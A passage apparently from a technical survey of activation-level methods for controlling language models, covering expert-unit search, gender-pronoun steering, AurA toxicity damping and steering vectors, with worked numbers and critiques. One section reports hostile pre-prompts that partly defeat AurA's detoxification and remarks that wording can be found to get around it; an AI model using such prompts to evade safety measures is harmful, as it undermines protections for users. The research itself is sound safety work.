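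Changing a steering vector's strength can change the kind of effect it has, as well as the size. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He trained it to do this, so ordinary steering vectors may behave much more predictably. Still, a good result at one strength doesn't guarantee that the same vector will work well at twice that strength.

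The curve can also differ from one kind of text to another. Xu, Pathak and colleagues varied the strength of GeDi, a method that adjusts token probabilities with a second, smaller language model. Perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English with GeDi off, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting they tested. A curve for Wikipedia text alone would not show this gap, so it makes sense to draw a separate curve for each kind of writing the model's users are likely to give it.

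## Finding the units that detect a concept

Changing the units that respond to a concept requires first finding them among several hundred thousand others. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) described a search in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* that needs only labelled sentences and one run of the model per sentence. Their 2022 paper on self-conditioning uses the same search and tests it more thoroughly.

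### How the search works

Suau and colleagues defined a concept using positive sentences, which contain it, and negative sentences, which don't. They took the sentences from OneSec, a collection of Wikipedia sentences in which one word is labeled with its meaning. For "bird", the positive sentences use the word to mean the animal, and the negative ones come from the entries for other words. They used more negatives than positives because sentences without birds vary more than sentences with them.

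The model then processes every sentence. Each unit produces one activation per token, so a 20-token sentence gives 20 numbers per unit. The search keeps only the largest, which leaves each unit with one number per sentence, whatever the sentence's length. In GPT-2 Large, Suau and colleagues did this for the outputs of four linear layers in each of the 36 transformer blocks, a total of 11,520 units per block and 414,720 in the model.

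If a unit detects birds, its number should be high for the positive sentences and low for the negative ones. Average precision (AP) measures how far this holds. To compute it, sort the sentences by the unit's activation, highest first. At each positive sentence, work out what share of the sentences down to that point are positive. AP is the average of those shares. Here is an invented unit with five sentences:

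| Rank | Activation | Contains the concept | Share of positives so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | no | |
| 3 | 1.2 | no | |
| 4 | 0.9 | yes | 2/4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | no | |

The positive sentences rank first and fourth, so

AP = (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75

The method uses each unit's raw activation as the prediction, without training a classifier. Average precision (AP) measures how well that activation ranks positive sentences above negative ones. A unit that ranks every positive sentence first scores 1, while one that ranks sentences at random scores roughly the share of positive sentences in the dataset, for example 0.33 when 500 out of 1,500 are positive. Scores from datasets with different shares of positive sentences therefore aren't strictly comparable.

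A small dataset would produce many false experts because there are so many units to choose from. With two positive and three negative sentences, for example, there are ten ways to place the positives among the five ranks, so a unit unrelated to the concept would have a one-in-ten chance of a perfect score. Out of 414,720 such units, about 41,000 would get one. With at least 100 sentences of each kind, a perfect score by luck is practically impossible.

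The last step is to rank all the units by AP, take the top k and hold them at fixed values while the model writes. Suau and colleagues write this intervention as

do(c, k): z_m := E[z_m | the sentence contains c], for every unit m in the top k

Here z_m is the activation of unit m, and the right-hand side is its mean over the positive sentences. For the invented unit above, the mean is (2.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.5. The 2020 version used the median instead. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, where it marks a variable that someone sets rather than observes. The number of units, k, is the strength of the intervention.

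The intervention relies on a language model's tendency to stay on the topic of its input. If the input is about football, the output usually is too. Holding the football units at the values they take on such text imitates an input about football, even if the prompt is about something else. The imitation is exaggerated because the fixed value is an average of each sentence's maximum, which keeps the unit near its usual peak at every token. This may be one reason why fixing many units ruins the generated text.

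Searching for the units that detect one concept takes 37 seconds: 24 to run GPT-2 on 1,500 sentences on a GPU, and 13 to compute AP for every unit on a CPU. Without a GPU, the search takes about 113 seconds. By comparison, fine-tuning GPT-2 on 40,000 sentences takes about 15 minutes per pass through the data.

### What the top units respond to

In the 2020 paper, Suau and colleagues built datasets for 1,641 concepts. For 1,344 of these, the negative sentences lack the keyword. In RoBERTa Large, which isn't designed to generate text, nearly all of these concepts had at least one unit with an AP above 0.90, and a typical concept had seven units that reached 0.95. The other 297 concepts were harder to detect because their negative sentences contain the same word with a different meaning, such as "note" meaning a reminder or a musical tone. For many of these, no single unit was a good detector.

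A high AP shows that a unit separates two sets of sentences, but the sets may differ in more than the concept. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which treats the reading of neurons as a measurement problem, lists sentences sampled from a corpus as a case where the concept is present but uncontrolled. Wikipedia sentences about birds are often about wildlife in general, so a top "bird" unit might respond to any animal. Using negative sentences with the same keyword rules out the possibility that the unit responds only to the word itself. A toxicity dataset drawn from online comments would leave many other possibilities, including that the unit responds to someone being addressed as "you" or, as the work on biased labels suggests, to mentions of minorities.

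Units also respond to more than one concept. Suau and colleagues took the top 1% of RoBERTa Large's units for each concept and divided the number that two concepts share by the number that belong to either. For "chair" and "table", both in the furniture sense, the result was 0.458, so about 63% of the top units for one were also top units for the other. The top 1% is some 2,200 units, far more than the interventions set to a fixed value, so the overlap among the top 30 could be quite different. Even so, the measured overlap is a reason to expect that intervening on one concept will also affect related ones.

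### From a few birds to nothing but birds

The effect of fixing more units is clearest in a series of continuations that GPT-2 Large wrote for "Once upon a time" as Suau and colleagues increased the number of fixed "bird" units. With no units fixed, the text is about a friend who taught high-school English. With 40, it is about treasures and a horse, still not about birds. With 60, it describes an invasion of house sparrows, and with 80, our ancestors ride on "chicken-like air wings". By about 200, the text has degenerated into repetition.

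They explain the collapse with the product-of-experts equation, in which the factor for the concept outweighs the one that keeps the text fluent as k grows. The examples fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that any large enough intervention breaks the model. *Steering into New Embedding Spaces* (2025) reports a similar trade-off when the concept is a language. Fixing the top units at their means made the target language more likely, but perplexity rose with the number of units fixed.

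The intervention can also target one meaning of a word. Intervening on the units for "lead" as an advantage in a race made the model write a sentence about a left-hander who starts at the front, and intervening on the units for "lead" as a metal produced one about nickel, zinc and copper.

Self-conditioning failed for the concept "work", whose best unit had an average precision of 0.85. It succeeded with 60 units each for "smoke", "gold" and "retirement", whose best units all scored above 0.99. With 40 "work" units fixed, the text was already ungrammatical and still didn't mention work, and with 100 it was mostly the word "work". Four concepts are too few to establish a threshold, but checking the best unit's score before steering takes no extra effort.

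### Balancing "he" and "she"

The main experiment in the 2022 paper measures how far the intervention can correct a gender bias. Suau and colleagues combined 61 occupations with 17 sentence openings to make 1,037 contexts, such as "The nurse said that" and "The warrior desired that". GPT-2 Medium continued each context 100 times at each strength, with k going from 0 to 300. They ran the experiment once with units for the concept "woman" and once with units for "man", and at each strength they computed

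Δp(c, k) = p(she or her | do(c, k)) − p(he or his | do(c, k))

The parity point is the strength at which this difference is zero. Its median was about 15 units for "woman" and 4 for "man", out of more than 220,000.

The researchers compared the method with FUDGE, which multiplies the model's token probabilities by a trained predictor's output, and with the word-list version of PPLM, which shifts activations using gradients. The table gives medians at the parity point. They used the original GPT, a separate model, to compute the perplexity of the generated text. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences the generated sentences share, so a lower score means more varied text.

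| Method | Perplexity, "woman" | Perplexity, "man" | Self-BLEU, "woman" | Self-BLEU, "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert units | 69.5 | 64.6 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| PPLM, word list | 288 | 262 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Comparing the methods at parity is sensible because each has then had the same effect on the pronouns, and they differ only in how much they degrade the text. The Self-BLEU column also matters, since repetitive text can get a low perplexity. Here the expert units score better on both perplexity and Self-BLEU.

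The comparison probably favors the expert-unit method, though. FUDGE and PPLM each worked from a list of one word, "woman" or "man", while the expert-unit method had hundreds of example sentences. At strong settings, FUDGE reached parity only when the listed word itself appeared with a probability above 0.5, and PPLM only when that probability was above 0.9. A list containing "she" and "her" would have targeted what the experiment measured. Suau and colleagues accept that a richer list could improve both methods, but note that it isn't obvious how to choose one.

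The PPLM result also shows a weakness in the parity measure, which would give a perfect score to a model that never wrote a pronoun. At large step sizes, the difference fell to zero because both pronoun probabilities fell to zero.

No single number of units balanced every context. For "woman", the middle 80% of parity points ran from 1 to about 19 units, and 38 contexts needed more than 20, many of them about warriors, priests, saints, cops and footballers. For "man", 16 contexts needed more than 20, and 15 of those were about nurses. Occupations with a stronger original bias generally needed more units to cancel it (the correlations were −0.81 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man", with opposite signs because the biases run in opposite directions). Using 15 units of "woman" for every prompt would therefore leave many warrior contexts biased towards "he" and push already balanced contexts towards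 "she". The correlation might help to choose the number of units for each prompt, but Suau and colleagues left that to future work.

Pronoun parity is also weak evidence about the rest of the sentence. With 30 "woman" units fixed, the printed continuations of "The warrior desired that" include one warrior who wants to be with her lover and another who wants to be able to bear children, and both count towards parity.

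### Detecting a concept and causing it

AP measures detection, but an intervention needs units that influence the output. A unit could detect birds perfectly and still have almost no effect if later layers give its output almost no weight. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that the two properties only partly overlap. They used three methods to rank the neurons of multilingual BERT by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as number and tense. Two methods used trained classifiers, and the third used the difference between a neuron's mean values for different labels. When they modified the top neurons from each ranking, the third method proved the best at picking neurons that the model used, although it was not the best at predicting the attributes.

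Suau and colleagues tested whether fixing the expert units with the highest AP changes the text more than fixing other units does. They fixed 30 units at a time, using "man" units for "The nurse said that" and "woman" units for "The doctor said that", starting with the top 30 and moving down the ranking. They also tried ten random sets of 30. The top 30 gave the highest probability of the intended pronoun, and the effect tended to shrink further down the ranking. But it rose again for ranks 121–150 in one context and 91–120 in the other, so some effective units ranked well below less effective ones.

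This is decent evidence that AP is useful for finding causal units, but it covers only two prompts and two closely related concepts, so it is rather thin evidence that AP is good at finding them. An exhaustive search is infeasible because there are about 10¹³⁶ ways to choose 30 units from GPT-2 Large.

In their 2020 paper, Suau and colleagues concluded that expert units are causal, which is true in the sense that forcing a group of them changes the output. But the model may normally use hundreds of other units when it writes about birds, and forcing these ones may be just one way to produce the same behaviour. An effect from forcing 30 units also doesn't show that each of them contributes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports many neurons specific to one language, including some that detect it almost perfectly, but no neuron that controls the output language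 by itself.

### What a ranking of single units leaves out

AP also favors units that activate more strongly when the concept is present. If a unit's activation drops whenever the concept appears, the two positives in the five-sentence example would rank fourth and fifth, for an AP of (1/4 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.325. That would place the unit at the bottom of the ranking among units, even though it separates the two groups perfectly.

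Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, tested whether such units matter. They adapted the search to six languages, using a unit's average activation instead of its maximum, and fixed the 1,000 units with the highest AP, the 1,000 with the lowest, or both. A 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model wrote Chinese in 6% of unprompted texts. Fixing the top units reduced that to 1%, while fixing the bottom units raised it to 89% and fixing both raised it to 90%. In Llama 2 7B, the average share across the six languages rose from 14.5% to 15.3% with the top units fixed and to 35.7% with both. The top units were enough in some cases, such as most languages in the smallest XGLM model, so leaving out the bottom units doesn't always matter, but it may matter for toxicity.

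Another problem is that the search scores each unit alone. Suau and colleagues acknowledge that picking the top k implicitly treats the units as independent. If the best 30 all carry the same signal, the other 29 add little to the first, and a unit with a lower score but a different signal might have been more useful. The search also misses concepts that only a combination of units represents. For example, if one unit responds to insults and another to text that addresses the reader, the two together could be a good detector of insults aimed at the reader, even though neither would be alone.

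How much this matters seems to depend on the concept. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) compared several ways of ranking neurons in translation models. Rankings that used several neurons jointly tended to pick out information about the current word's identity, while those based on correlations between single neurons tended to pick out its position in the sentence. Position is simple enough for a few neurons to represent, but word identity is often spread over many. Toxicity depends on vocabulary, target and tone, so it is probably more like word identity.

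Fixing each unit at its own mean can create a combination that never occurs. For example, if exactly one of two units is active in every positive sentence, with a value of 2 while the other stays at 0, and each is active in half of the sentences, then both means are 1. The intervention holds the pair at (1, 1), although the model only produced (2, 0) and (0, 2). A method that used the units' joint distribution could avoid this, and Suau and colleagues suggest it might also capture more abstract concepts, such as poetry or formal style.

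### Setting the units to zero

Suau and colleagues found that setting a concept's expert units to zero didn't remove the concept, which is surprising if those units cause it to appear. They gave no figures, so the size of the failure is unknown.

Redundancy is one plausible explanation. An intervention can add a concept through a single route to the output, but it must block every route to remove one. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that for some complex properties, such as detailed syntactic labels, even randomly chosen neurons predicted the property well, because the information was spread across the network. If toxicity is similarly spread out, zeroing the best 30 detectors would leave many others intact.

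Setting a unit to 0 may also be the wrong way to suppress toxic output. If a unit averages 3 on toxic text and 2 on clean text, 0 is a value that neither kind normally produces, so the later layers receive an input unlike those they were trained on. Methods that reduce a unit's activation instead of setting it to 0 avoid part of this problem.

Suau and colleagues didn't test expert units on toxic text, and they listed their use against aggressive language as a direction for future research.

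## Damping the units that respond to toxic text

In 2022, Suau's group remarked, without giving figures, that setting expert units to zero did not remove a concept. Suau and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 in *Whispering Experts*, this time trying to remove toxic text. Zeroing helped a little when they chose the number of units carefully, but ruined the model when they chose too many. Damping the units instead of zeroing them worked better on most of the models they tried.

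### Three ways to turn a unit down

All three interventions start from a ranking of units by how well each one detects toxic sentences. Zeroing sets the output of the top k units to 0 at every token, and the user has to choose k.

Constant damping multiplies the outputs of the top k units by the same factor α, between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 is the same as zeroing, and a factor of 1 changes nothing. With a factor in between, later layers still receive a weaker version of each unit's output, some of which may be unrelated to toxicity. The user has to choose both k and α.

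AurA, short for "AUROC adaptation", gives each unit its own factor, which depends only on how well that unit detects toxicity. There is nothing for the user to choose:

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) if the unit's AUROC is above 0.5

α = 1 otherwise

AUROC appeared earlier as a score for toxicity classifiers. Here the classifier is a single unit, and its score for a sentence is its highest activation on any token. Across all pairs of a toxic and a non-toxic sentence, the AUROC is the share in which the toxic sentence has the higher score, with ties counting as half.

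Take the invented unit from the previous section, whose activations on five sentences were 2.1, 1.6, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, and suppose that the first and fourth sentences are toxic. Two toxic and three non-toxic sentences make six pairs. The toxic sentence at 2.1 beats all three non-toxic ones, while the toxic sentence at 0.9 beats only the one at 0.3. So

AUROC = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

α = 1 − 2(4/6 − 1/2) = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

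AurA would multiply this unit's output by two thirds, turning 2.1 into 1.4. The factor happens to equal the unit's AUROC. A better detector, with an AUROC of 0.9, gets a factor of 0.2, which would turn 2.1 into 0.42.

The 2022 search instead ranked units by average precision, which gives an unrelated unit a chance score that depends on the mix of sentences. With AUROC, the chance score is always 0.5, which gives AurA an obvious cutoff. The choice of measure seems to matter little for the ranking itself, since zeroing units produced similar trade-off curves with either measure on one model, MPT-7B.

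A cut-off at 0.5 selects a huge number of units, because about half of those unrelated to toxicity will score slightly above it by chance. This matters little for AurA, which barely changes such units. With 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences, an unrelated unit should score between 0.47 and 0.53 about 19 times in 20, and AurA multiplies the output of a unit that scores 0.53 by 0.94.

The factor applies to every token, whether or not the text is toxic. If a unit averages 3 on toxic text and 2 on clean text, a factor of 0.2 reduces these averages to 0.6 and 0.4. The later layers then get a much weaker signal of toxicity, but on clean text they also get 0.4 instead of the usual 2. So AurA only partly solves the problem with zeroing, and it helps least with the units that best detect toxicity. In the models that Suau and colleagues tested, the smallest factors were roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so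 even these units kept some of their signal.

Like the 2022 search, AurA skips every unit that becomes less active on toxic text. Imitating clean text would require making those units more active, which AurA never does.

### Writing the factors into the weights

Each of the layers that AurA edits computes z = Wx + b, where x is the incoming vector, W is a grid of weights and b is a list of constants called biases. The output of unit m depends only on row m of W and entry m of b, so

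αₘzₘ = (αₘWₘ)x + αₘbₘ

Multiplying that row and that bias by αₘ once, before anyone uses the model, has the same effect as multiplying the unit's output at every token. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. For the input (1, 1) it produces 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If αₘ is 0.2, the weights become 0.4 and −0.2, the bias becomes 0.1, and the output is 0.3, a fifth of 1.5.

This works because both the search and the damping use the unit's output before any nonlinear function acts on it. Halving the input to such a function doesn't generally halve its output, so scaling the row would not have the same effect as applying the factor after the function.

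The edited model has the same size and performs the same operations as before, so running it takes no extra computation. DExperts, which uses an expert and an anti-expert, has to run three language models at once. Zeroing and constant damping can go into the weights in the same way.

This procedure edits the weights without training the model. The user runs the model once on each labelled sentence, counts pairs, and multiplies rows of weights by the resulting factors. The procedure uses no loss or gradient, and the user does not check the new weights and adjust them, whereas training changes the weights many times, each time following a gradient that should lower some loss. Because the labels affect the result, the procedure could still be called a very crude kind of fitting. The user can easily undo the edit by restoring a saved copy of the original rows or dividing by the factors.

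### Results on seven models

Suau and colleagues found the units using 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw's collection of Wikipedia comments. They searched the linear layers outside the attention blocks. These layers contain 384,000 units in GPT-2 XL, the smallest model at 1.5 billion parameters, and about 2.5 million in Falcon-40B, the largest. All the models except GPT-2 XL come from four open-weight families released in 2023: Falcon, MPT, Llama 2 and Mistral.

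Each model generated 25 continuations for each of 5,000 RealToxicityPrompts prompts. The toxicity score is the share of prompts for which the RoBERTa classifier labeled at least one continuation toxic. For zeroing, the experimenters tried many values of k and kept the best one within the 2-point perplexity limit, but they tried AurA only once.

| Model | Toxicity, unaltered | Toxicity, zeroing | Perplexity change, zeroing | Toxicity, AurA | Perplexity change, AurA |
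|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38.2% | 34.8% (1.1×) | −0.17 | 28.9% (1.3×) | −0.96 |
| Falcon-7B | 38.2% | 34.6% (1.1×) | −0.01 | 18.0% (2.1×) | +0.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 39.5% | 38.9% (1.0×) | −0.01 | 24.3% (1.6×) | +0.24 |
| MPT-7B | 33.3% | 29.0% (1.1×) | +0.06 | 18.7% (1.8×) | +0.34 |
| MPT-30B | 39.2% | 34.1% (1.1×) | +0.06 | 24.0% (1.6×) | +0.26 |
| Llama-2-7B | 37.9% | 13.1% (2.9×) | +1.94 | 21.8% (1.7×) | +1.98 |
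| Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 10.3% (3.7×) | +0.54 | 17.3% (2.2×) | +0.72 |

AurA's largest reduction was on Mistral-7B, where 2.2 times fewer prompts led to a toxic continuation, compared with 2.1 times fewer on Falcon-7B. Perplexity rose by 6% for Falcon-7B, 12% for Mistral-7B and 33% for Llama-2-7B. These increases look small in points, but I would not call the last one minimal. In both model families with two sizes, the reduction in toxicity was smaller on the larger model. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the method works equally well on much bigger models.

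AurA reduced toxic output by a much larger proportion after non-toxic prompts than after toxic ones. For Falcon-7B, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 28.6% to 8.7% for non-toxic prompts and from 73.7% to 52.2% for toxic ones.

The experimenters also checked whether AurA makes toxic text less likely without affecting other text. On Falcon-7B, perplexity rose 82% on toxic comments, from 171 to 312, and 6% on Wikipedia. So the damping mostly affected toxic text, though it was far from perfectly selective. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity on toxic comments rose from 57 to about 3,850, which suggests that AurA changed this model more drastically than the others.

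### Where zeroing did better

On Mistral-7B, zeroing beat AurA on both measures in the table. It cut toxicity by a factor of 3.7 and raised perplexity by 0.54 points. Its average on common-sense questions was nearly the same as AurA's (56.9 and 57.2). The search over k gave zeroing some advantage, but zeroing looks like the better choice on this model for anyone willing to do that search. The best constant factor the experimenters found for Mistral-7B was 0, which is equivalent to zeroing.

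The results for Llama-2-7B are less clear. Zeroing the units reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.9, compared with 1.7 for AurA, at about the same perplexity. However, it lowered the average common-sense score by 4 points and the score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, from 49.0 to 31.8. AurA lowered the TriviaQA score only to 46.4.

Suau and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible. Mistral and Llama 2 use a type of layer called SwiGLU, which the other five models lack. It computes two vectors from its input, passes one (the gate) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate. The search covered the units in both vectors. If two matching units both have positive outputs and both get a factor of 0.5, their product falls to a quarter or less, so a moderate factor can have a strong effect. A zero in either unit makes their product zero. This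 might partly explain why the two models behaved differently, but the researchers left the question to future work.

### Taking AurA apart on MPT-7B

AurA affects more units than zeroing does, and it affects each by a different amount. The experimenters varied these two differences separately on MPT-7B. Zeroing every unit with an AUROC above 0.5 pushed perplexity past 1,000, making the model useless, and so did multiplying all of these units by one constant. (A constant close enough to 1 would leave any model nearly unchanged, so this result must concern lower constants.) AurA acts on the same units but raised perplexity by 0.34, so giving each unit its own factor makes it possible to intervene on so many.

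The alternative is to apply the constant factor to fewer units. With a factor of 0.5, constant damping gave a better trade-off than zeroing for up to about 4,000 units, or 0.6% of those searched. Zeroing more than 2,000 units started to make the output more toxic as well as less fluent. At the best combination of k and α, constant damping cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92 points, while AurA cut toxicity by a factor of 1.8 and raised perplexity by 0.34 points.

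Suau and colleagues call these results similar and consider it an advantage that AurA needs no search. That seems fair, but the lack of an adjustable setting is also a limitation. Constant damping lets a user accept another half a point of perplexity in exchange for less toxic text, while AurA's formula fixes the trade-off.

Damping random sets of units, in five runs, made perplexity worse and hardly changed toxicity. This is better evidence than the 2022 paper's two-prompt test with "he" and "she" that the ranking finds units that influence the output, though both tests concern a whole set of units rather than each one.

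### Common-sense tests and human judgements

To check for lost abilities, the experimenters ran five question-answering tests and averaged the scores. AurA lowered the average by 2.4 points on Falcon-7B, by 1.2 on MPT-7B and by 1.0 on MPT-30B, and by less on the others. (For Llama-2-7B, the scores on the separate tests give an average that rises by 0.2, while the paper's main results have it falling by 0.2.)

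Some large changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average. Falcon-7B dropped from 38.2 to 22.7 on TriviaQA and rose from 34.3 to 39.7 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. MPT-7B lost 9.4 points on TriviaQA and gained 4.8 on TruthfulQA. TriviaQA is the only one of the five tests in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing one, so the difference looks like an example of the weakness of multiple-choice tests described earlier.

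Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which accepts only exact matches. When asked where the Orioles baseball team comes from, the unaltered Falcon-7B answered "Baltimore", while the damped model gave a correct answer in a full sentence and was marked wrong. When the experimenters also accepted answers that contained the original model's answer, Falcon-7B's loss shrank from 15.5 points to about 9. A loss of about 9 points out of 38 is still large for a method that its authors describe as preserving these abilities.

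For the human evaluation, each model continued 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts with and without AurA, and five annotators from a pool of 108 compared each pair of continuations. Averaged across the seven models, they judged AurA's text less toxic in 35% of pairs and the original model's text less toxic in 14%, with no difference in the rest. The paper summarizes this as about half as toxic, which is a loose reading because the annotators judged only which text was more toxic, not by how much. The advantage was clearest for Falcon-7B (44% against 10%) and slight for GPT-2 XL (28% against 23%).

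The same annotators judged how well each continuation fitted its prompt. AurA's continuation was less coherent than the other in 32% of pairs and more coherent in 14%. For Llama-2-7B, it was less coherent in half the pairs and more coherent in 7%, which is consistent with this model's large rise in perplexity.

AurA probably makes some text less coherent in ways that a change in tone doesn't explain. A clean continuation of a toxic opening may well seem less coherent just because the tone changes, and Suau and colleagues say that coherence falls more often when AurA makes a text less toxic. Their breakdown gives this claim little support, since AurA's text was less toxic in 39% of the pairs where it was less coherent and in 40% of the pairs where it was more coherent.

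### Helpful and hostile instructions

Suau and colleagues also tested whether damping still works when instructions push the model towards or away from toxic text. They used Falcon-7B-instruct, an instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B, and placed a sentence or two of instructions (a pre-prompt) before each test prompt.

With no pre-prompt, the model's toxicity score was 38.5%, and AurA alone reduced it to 17.5%, a factor of 2.2. Eleven helpful pre-prompts, such as a request to avoid saying anything harmful, reduced the score by a factor of 1.28 on average when used alone. Two made it slightly worse, including one that listed harmful, racist, sexist and other content to avoid. Pre-prompts and AurA together reduced the score by a factor of 2.35 on average. The largest reduction, a factor of 2.94, came from telling the model to write like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi.

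Most of the toxicity reduction from combining AurA with a pre-prompt comes from AurA. Adding a pre-prompt to AurA improved the average reduction only from 2.20 to 2.35, and three of the eleven pre-prompts made the output more toxic than AurA alone did. The paper correctly describes the same result as AurA boosting the effect of pre-prompts from 1.28 to 2.35.

The other twelve pre-prompts were hostile and raised toxicity by a factor of 1.58 on average. AurA halved the resulting scores, and for ten of the twelve it brought them below 38.5%, the original model's score without any pre-prompt. For example, after an instruction not to say anything nice, the unaltered model completed "Giraffes are" with "stupid" and "ugly", while the damped model gave facts about hoofed mammals and Africa.

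AurA did badly on the other two. Toxicity fell only from 86.0% to 61.2% when the model was told to write text that was as harmful and unethical as possible and also "foolish, turbulent, and unethical". It fell from 76.7% to 69.7% when the model was told to sound like a combative, unethical and foolish person.

Suau and colleagues attribute these failures to the concepts "unethical" and "foolish", which the Jigsaw sentences may not capture. The explanation is doubtful for "unethical", since AurA worked well against a pre-prompt that called for less ethical and moral language (from 74.8% to 30.3%). "Foolish" does appear in both failures and in none of the other ten, but two cases are too few to confirm that it is the cause. Whatever the cause, damping can only cover what the labelled sentences contain, and someone who wants toxic text can look for a wording that gets around it.

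### Later tests and successors

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024), by largely the same research group, includes AurA results on two newer models. It scores only one continuation for each of 1,000 prompts, so its baseline toxicity figures are much lower than those above. AurA reduced toxicity from 4.2% to 2.1% on Gemma 2 2B and from 5.8% to 1.9% on Llama 3 8B, while raising perplexity by 0.21 and 0.45 points, respectively. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test barely changed. Llama 3 has the same kind of gated layers as Llama 2, yet its perplexity rose by only 5%, so gating alone can't explain the damage to Llama 2.

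The paper's own method, Linear-AcT, reduced toxicity by factors of 7.5 and 4.3, compared with 2.0 and 3.1 for AurA. On Llama 3 8B the two methods raised perplexity by nearly the same amount, which makes the comparison fairly clean, although Linear-AcT lost 0.8 points on MMLU and AurA lost none. AurA had almost no effect on either model's truthfulness, even though Suau and colleagues had expected it to work for any concept that a set of sentences can represent.

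Researchers outside the group have also tested AurA. In *Redefining Experts* (2025), Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues re-implemented zeroing, constant damping and AurA and compared them with their own method, EigenShift, which edits only the model's final layer. They argue that AurA doesn't distinguish units that detect toxicity from units that generate it. Damping the detectors may weaken the model's ability to recognise toxic text, which it needs for tasks such as moderating comments.

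They also found that single neurons are poor detectors, with an average AUROC of about 0.55 on Jigsaw comments, and that whole layers do better, at 0.63. I think the low average is a weak objection to AurA, which assumes that most units are poor detectors and hardly changes them. The best units in the original experiments reached about 0.85 to 0.9.

EigenShift beat AurA on four of the five models and roughly matched it on MPT-7B, according to a score that Shaik and colleagues devised to combine toxicity and perplexity. The score is the harmonic mean of T, the fraction of toxicity removed, and 1/(1 + |P|), where P is the relative change in perplexity. It penalizes lost fluency rather lightly. A method that removed all toxicity but doubled perplexity would get 0.67, the same as one that removed half the toxicity and left perplexity unchanged. Their headline result is a 58% reduction in toxicity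 with a 3.62-point increase in perplexity, well over the 2-point limit for tuned methods in the AurA experiments.

In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about detection and generation. They argue that methods that rely on activation statistics, including AurA, may find what predicts toxicity but miss what causes it. The random-set control on MPT-7B partly addresses this concern, since damping the selected units did reduce toxicity. But it can't show that AurA found the best units to damp, and Singh and colleagues didn't compare their method with AurA.

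Work on fine-tuning suggests that AurA may also be missing something because it only turns units down. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) studied Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Earlier explanations attributed its effect on toxicity solely to the damping of toxic neurons. In four models, Yang and colleagues found that the training shifted activations across all the neurons in the layers outside attention, including groups that promote the opposite of toxicity.

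Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, correctly object that AurA's user has to find the units again for every model, but their own methods also have to locate the toxic layers in each model, which were early in TinyLlama and late in Llama 3.2 3B. Their results give some support to AurA's choice of layers. According to one of their two safety classifiers, editing layers outside attention cut unsafe output by 6.4 and 5.6 percentage points in these two models, while editing only attention layers raised it by 4.6 and 3.6.

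The most direct successor to AurA is *SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025), which applies AurA's formula to models that take both pictures and text. It uses 2,163 pairs of toxic and non-toxic answers to find the units, and damps only those above an AUROC threshold that the user sets, so the method needs tuning again. The average share of harmful answers fell from 45.0% to 4.5% on a test that included fraud, malware and physical harm as well as hate speech. The test differs too much from RealToxicityPrompts for a comparison with AurA's results on text, but the drop is an encouraging sign that damping can reduce more than rude language.

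For text, AurA is now mainly a simple baseline, and not all researchers include it. A toxicity comparison in *LinEAS* (2025) includes Linear-AcT but not AurA, and *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, describes AurA but tests DExperts instead. The newest text models with AurA results in these works are Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, both from 2024. AurA still needs no tuning and adds no computation when the model runs, but users who can accept some of either have stronger options.

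Suau and colleagues guessed that intervening only when unwanted content appears would preserve more of the model's abilities. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) and *GAPS* (2026) have since pursued this idea with other steering methods.

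## Shifting activations with steering vectors and transport maps

AurA scales each unit according to how well that unit alone detects toxicity, so it misses patterns that appear only across several units. Suppose two units produce the values (3, 1) and (1, 3) on two toxic sentences, and (2, 0) and (0, 2) on two clean ones. Each unit ranks the toxic sentence higher in only three of the four toxic-clean pairs, an AUROC of 0.75. But the two values add up to 4 on both toxic sentences and 2 on both clean ones, so their sum separates the groups perfectly. Subtracting 1 from each unit turns the toxic values into the clean ones.

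Steering methods extend this to whole layers. They treat a layer's activation as a point in a space with one dimension per unit (2,304 in Gemma 2 2B) and move the point from where activations for toxic text tend to lie towards where those for clean text do.

### The difference in means

The simplest way to move the point is to add the same vector v every time. To find v, the user runs the model on toxic and clean sentences, records one activation vector per sentence at some layer, and averages each group. If v should bring the toxic average to the clean average, then m_toxic + v = m_clean, so

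v = m_clean − m_toxic

In the example above, the averages are (2, 2) and (1, 1), and v is (−1, −1). With equally many sentences in each group, this v also minimises the total squared distance between the shifted toxic vectors and the clean ones, whichever toxic vector one pairs with which clean one. While the model writes, the intervention replaces an activation a with

a + λv

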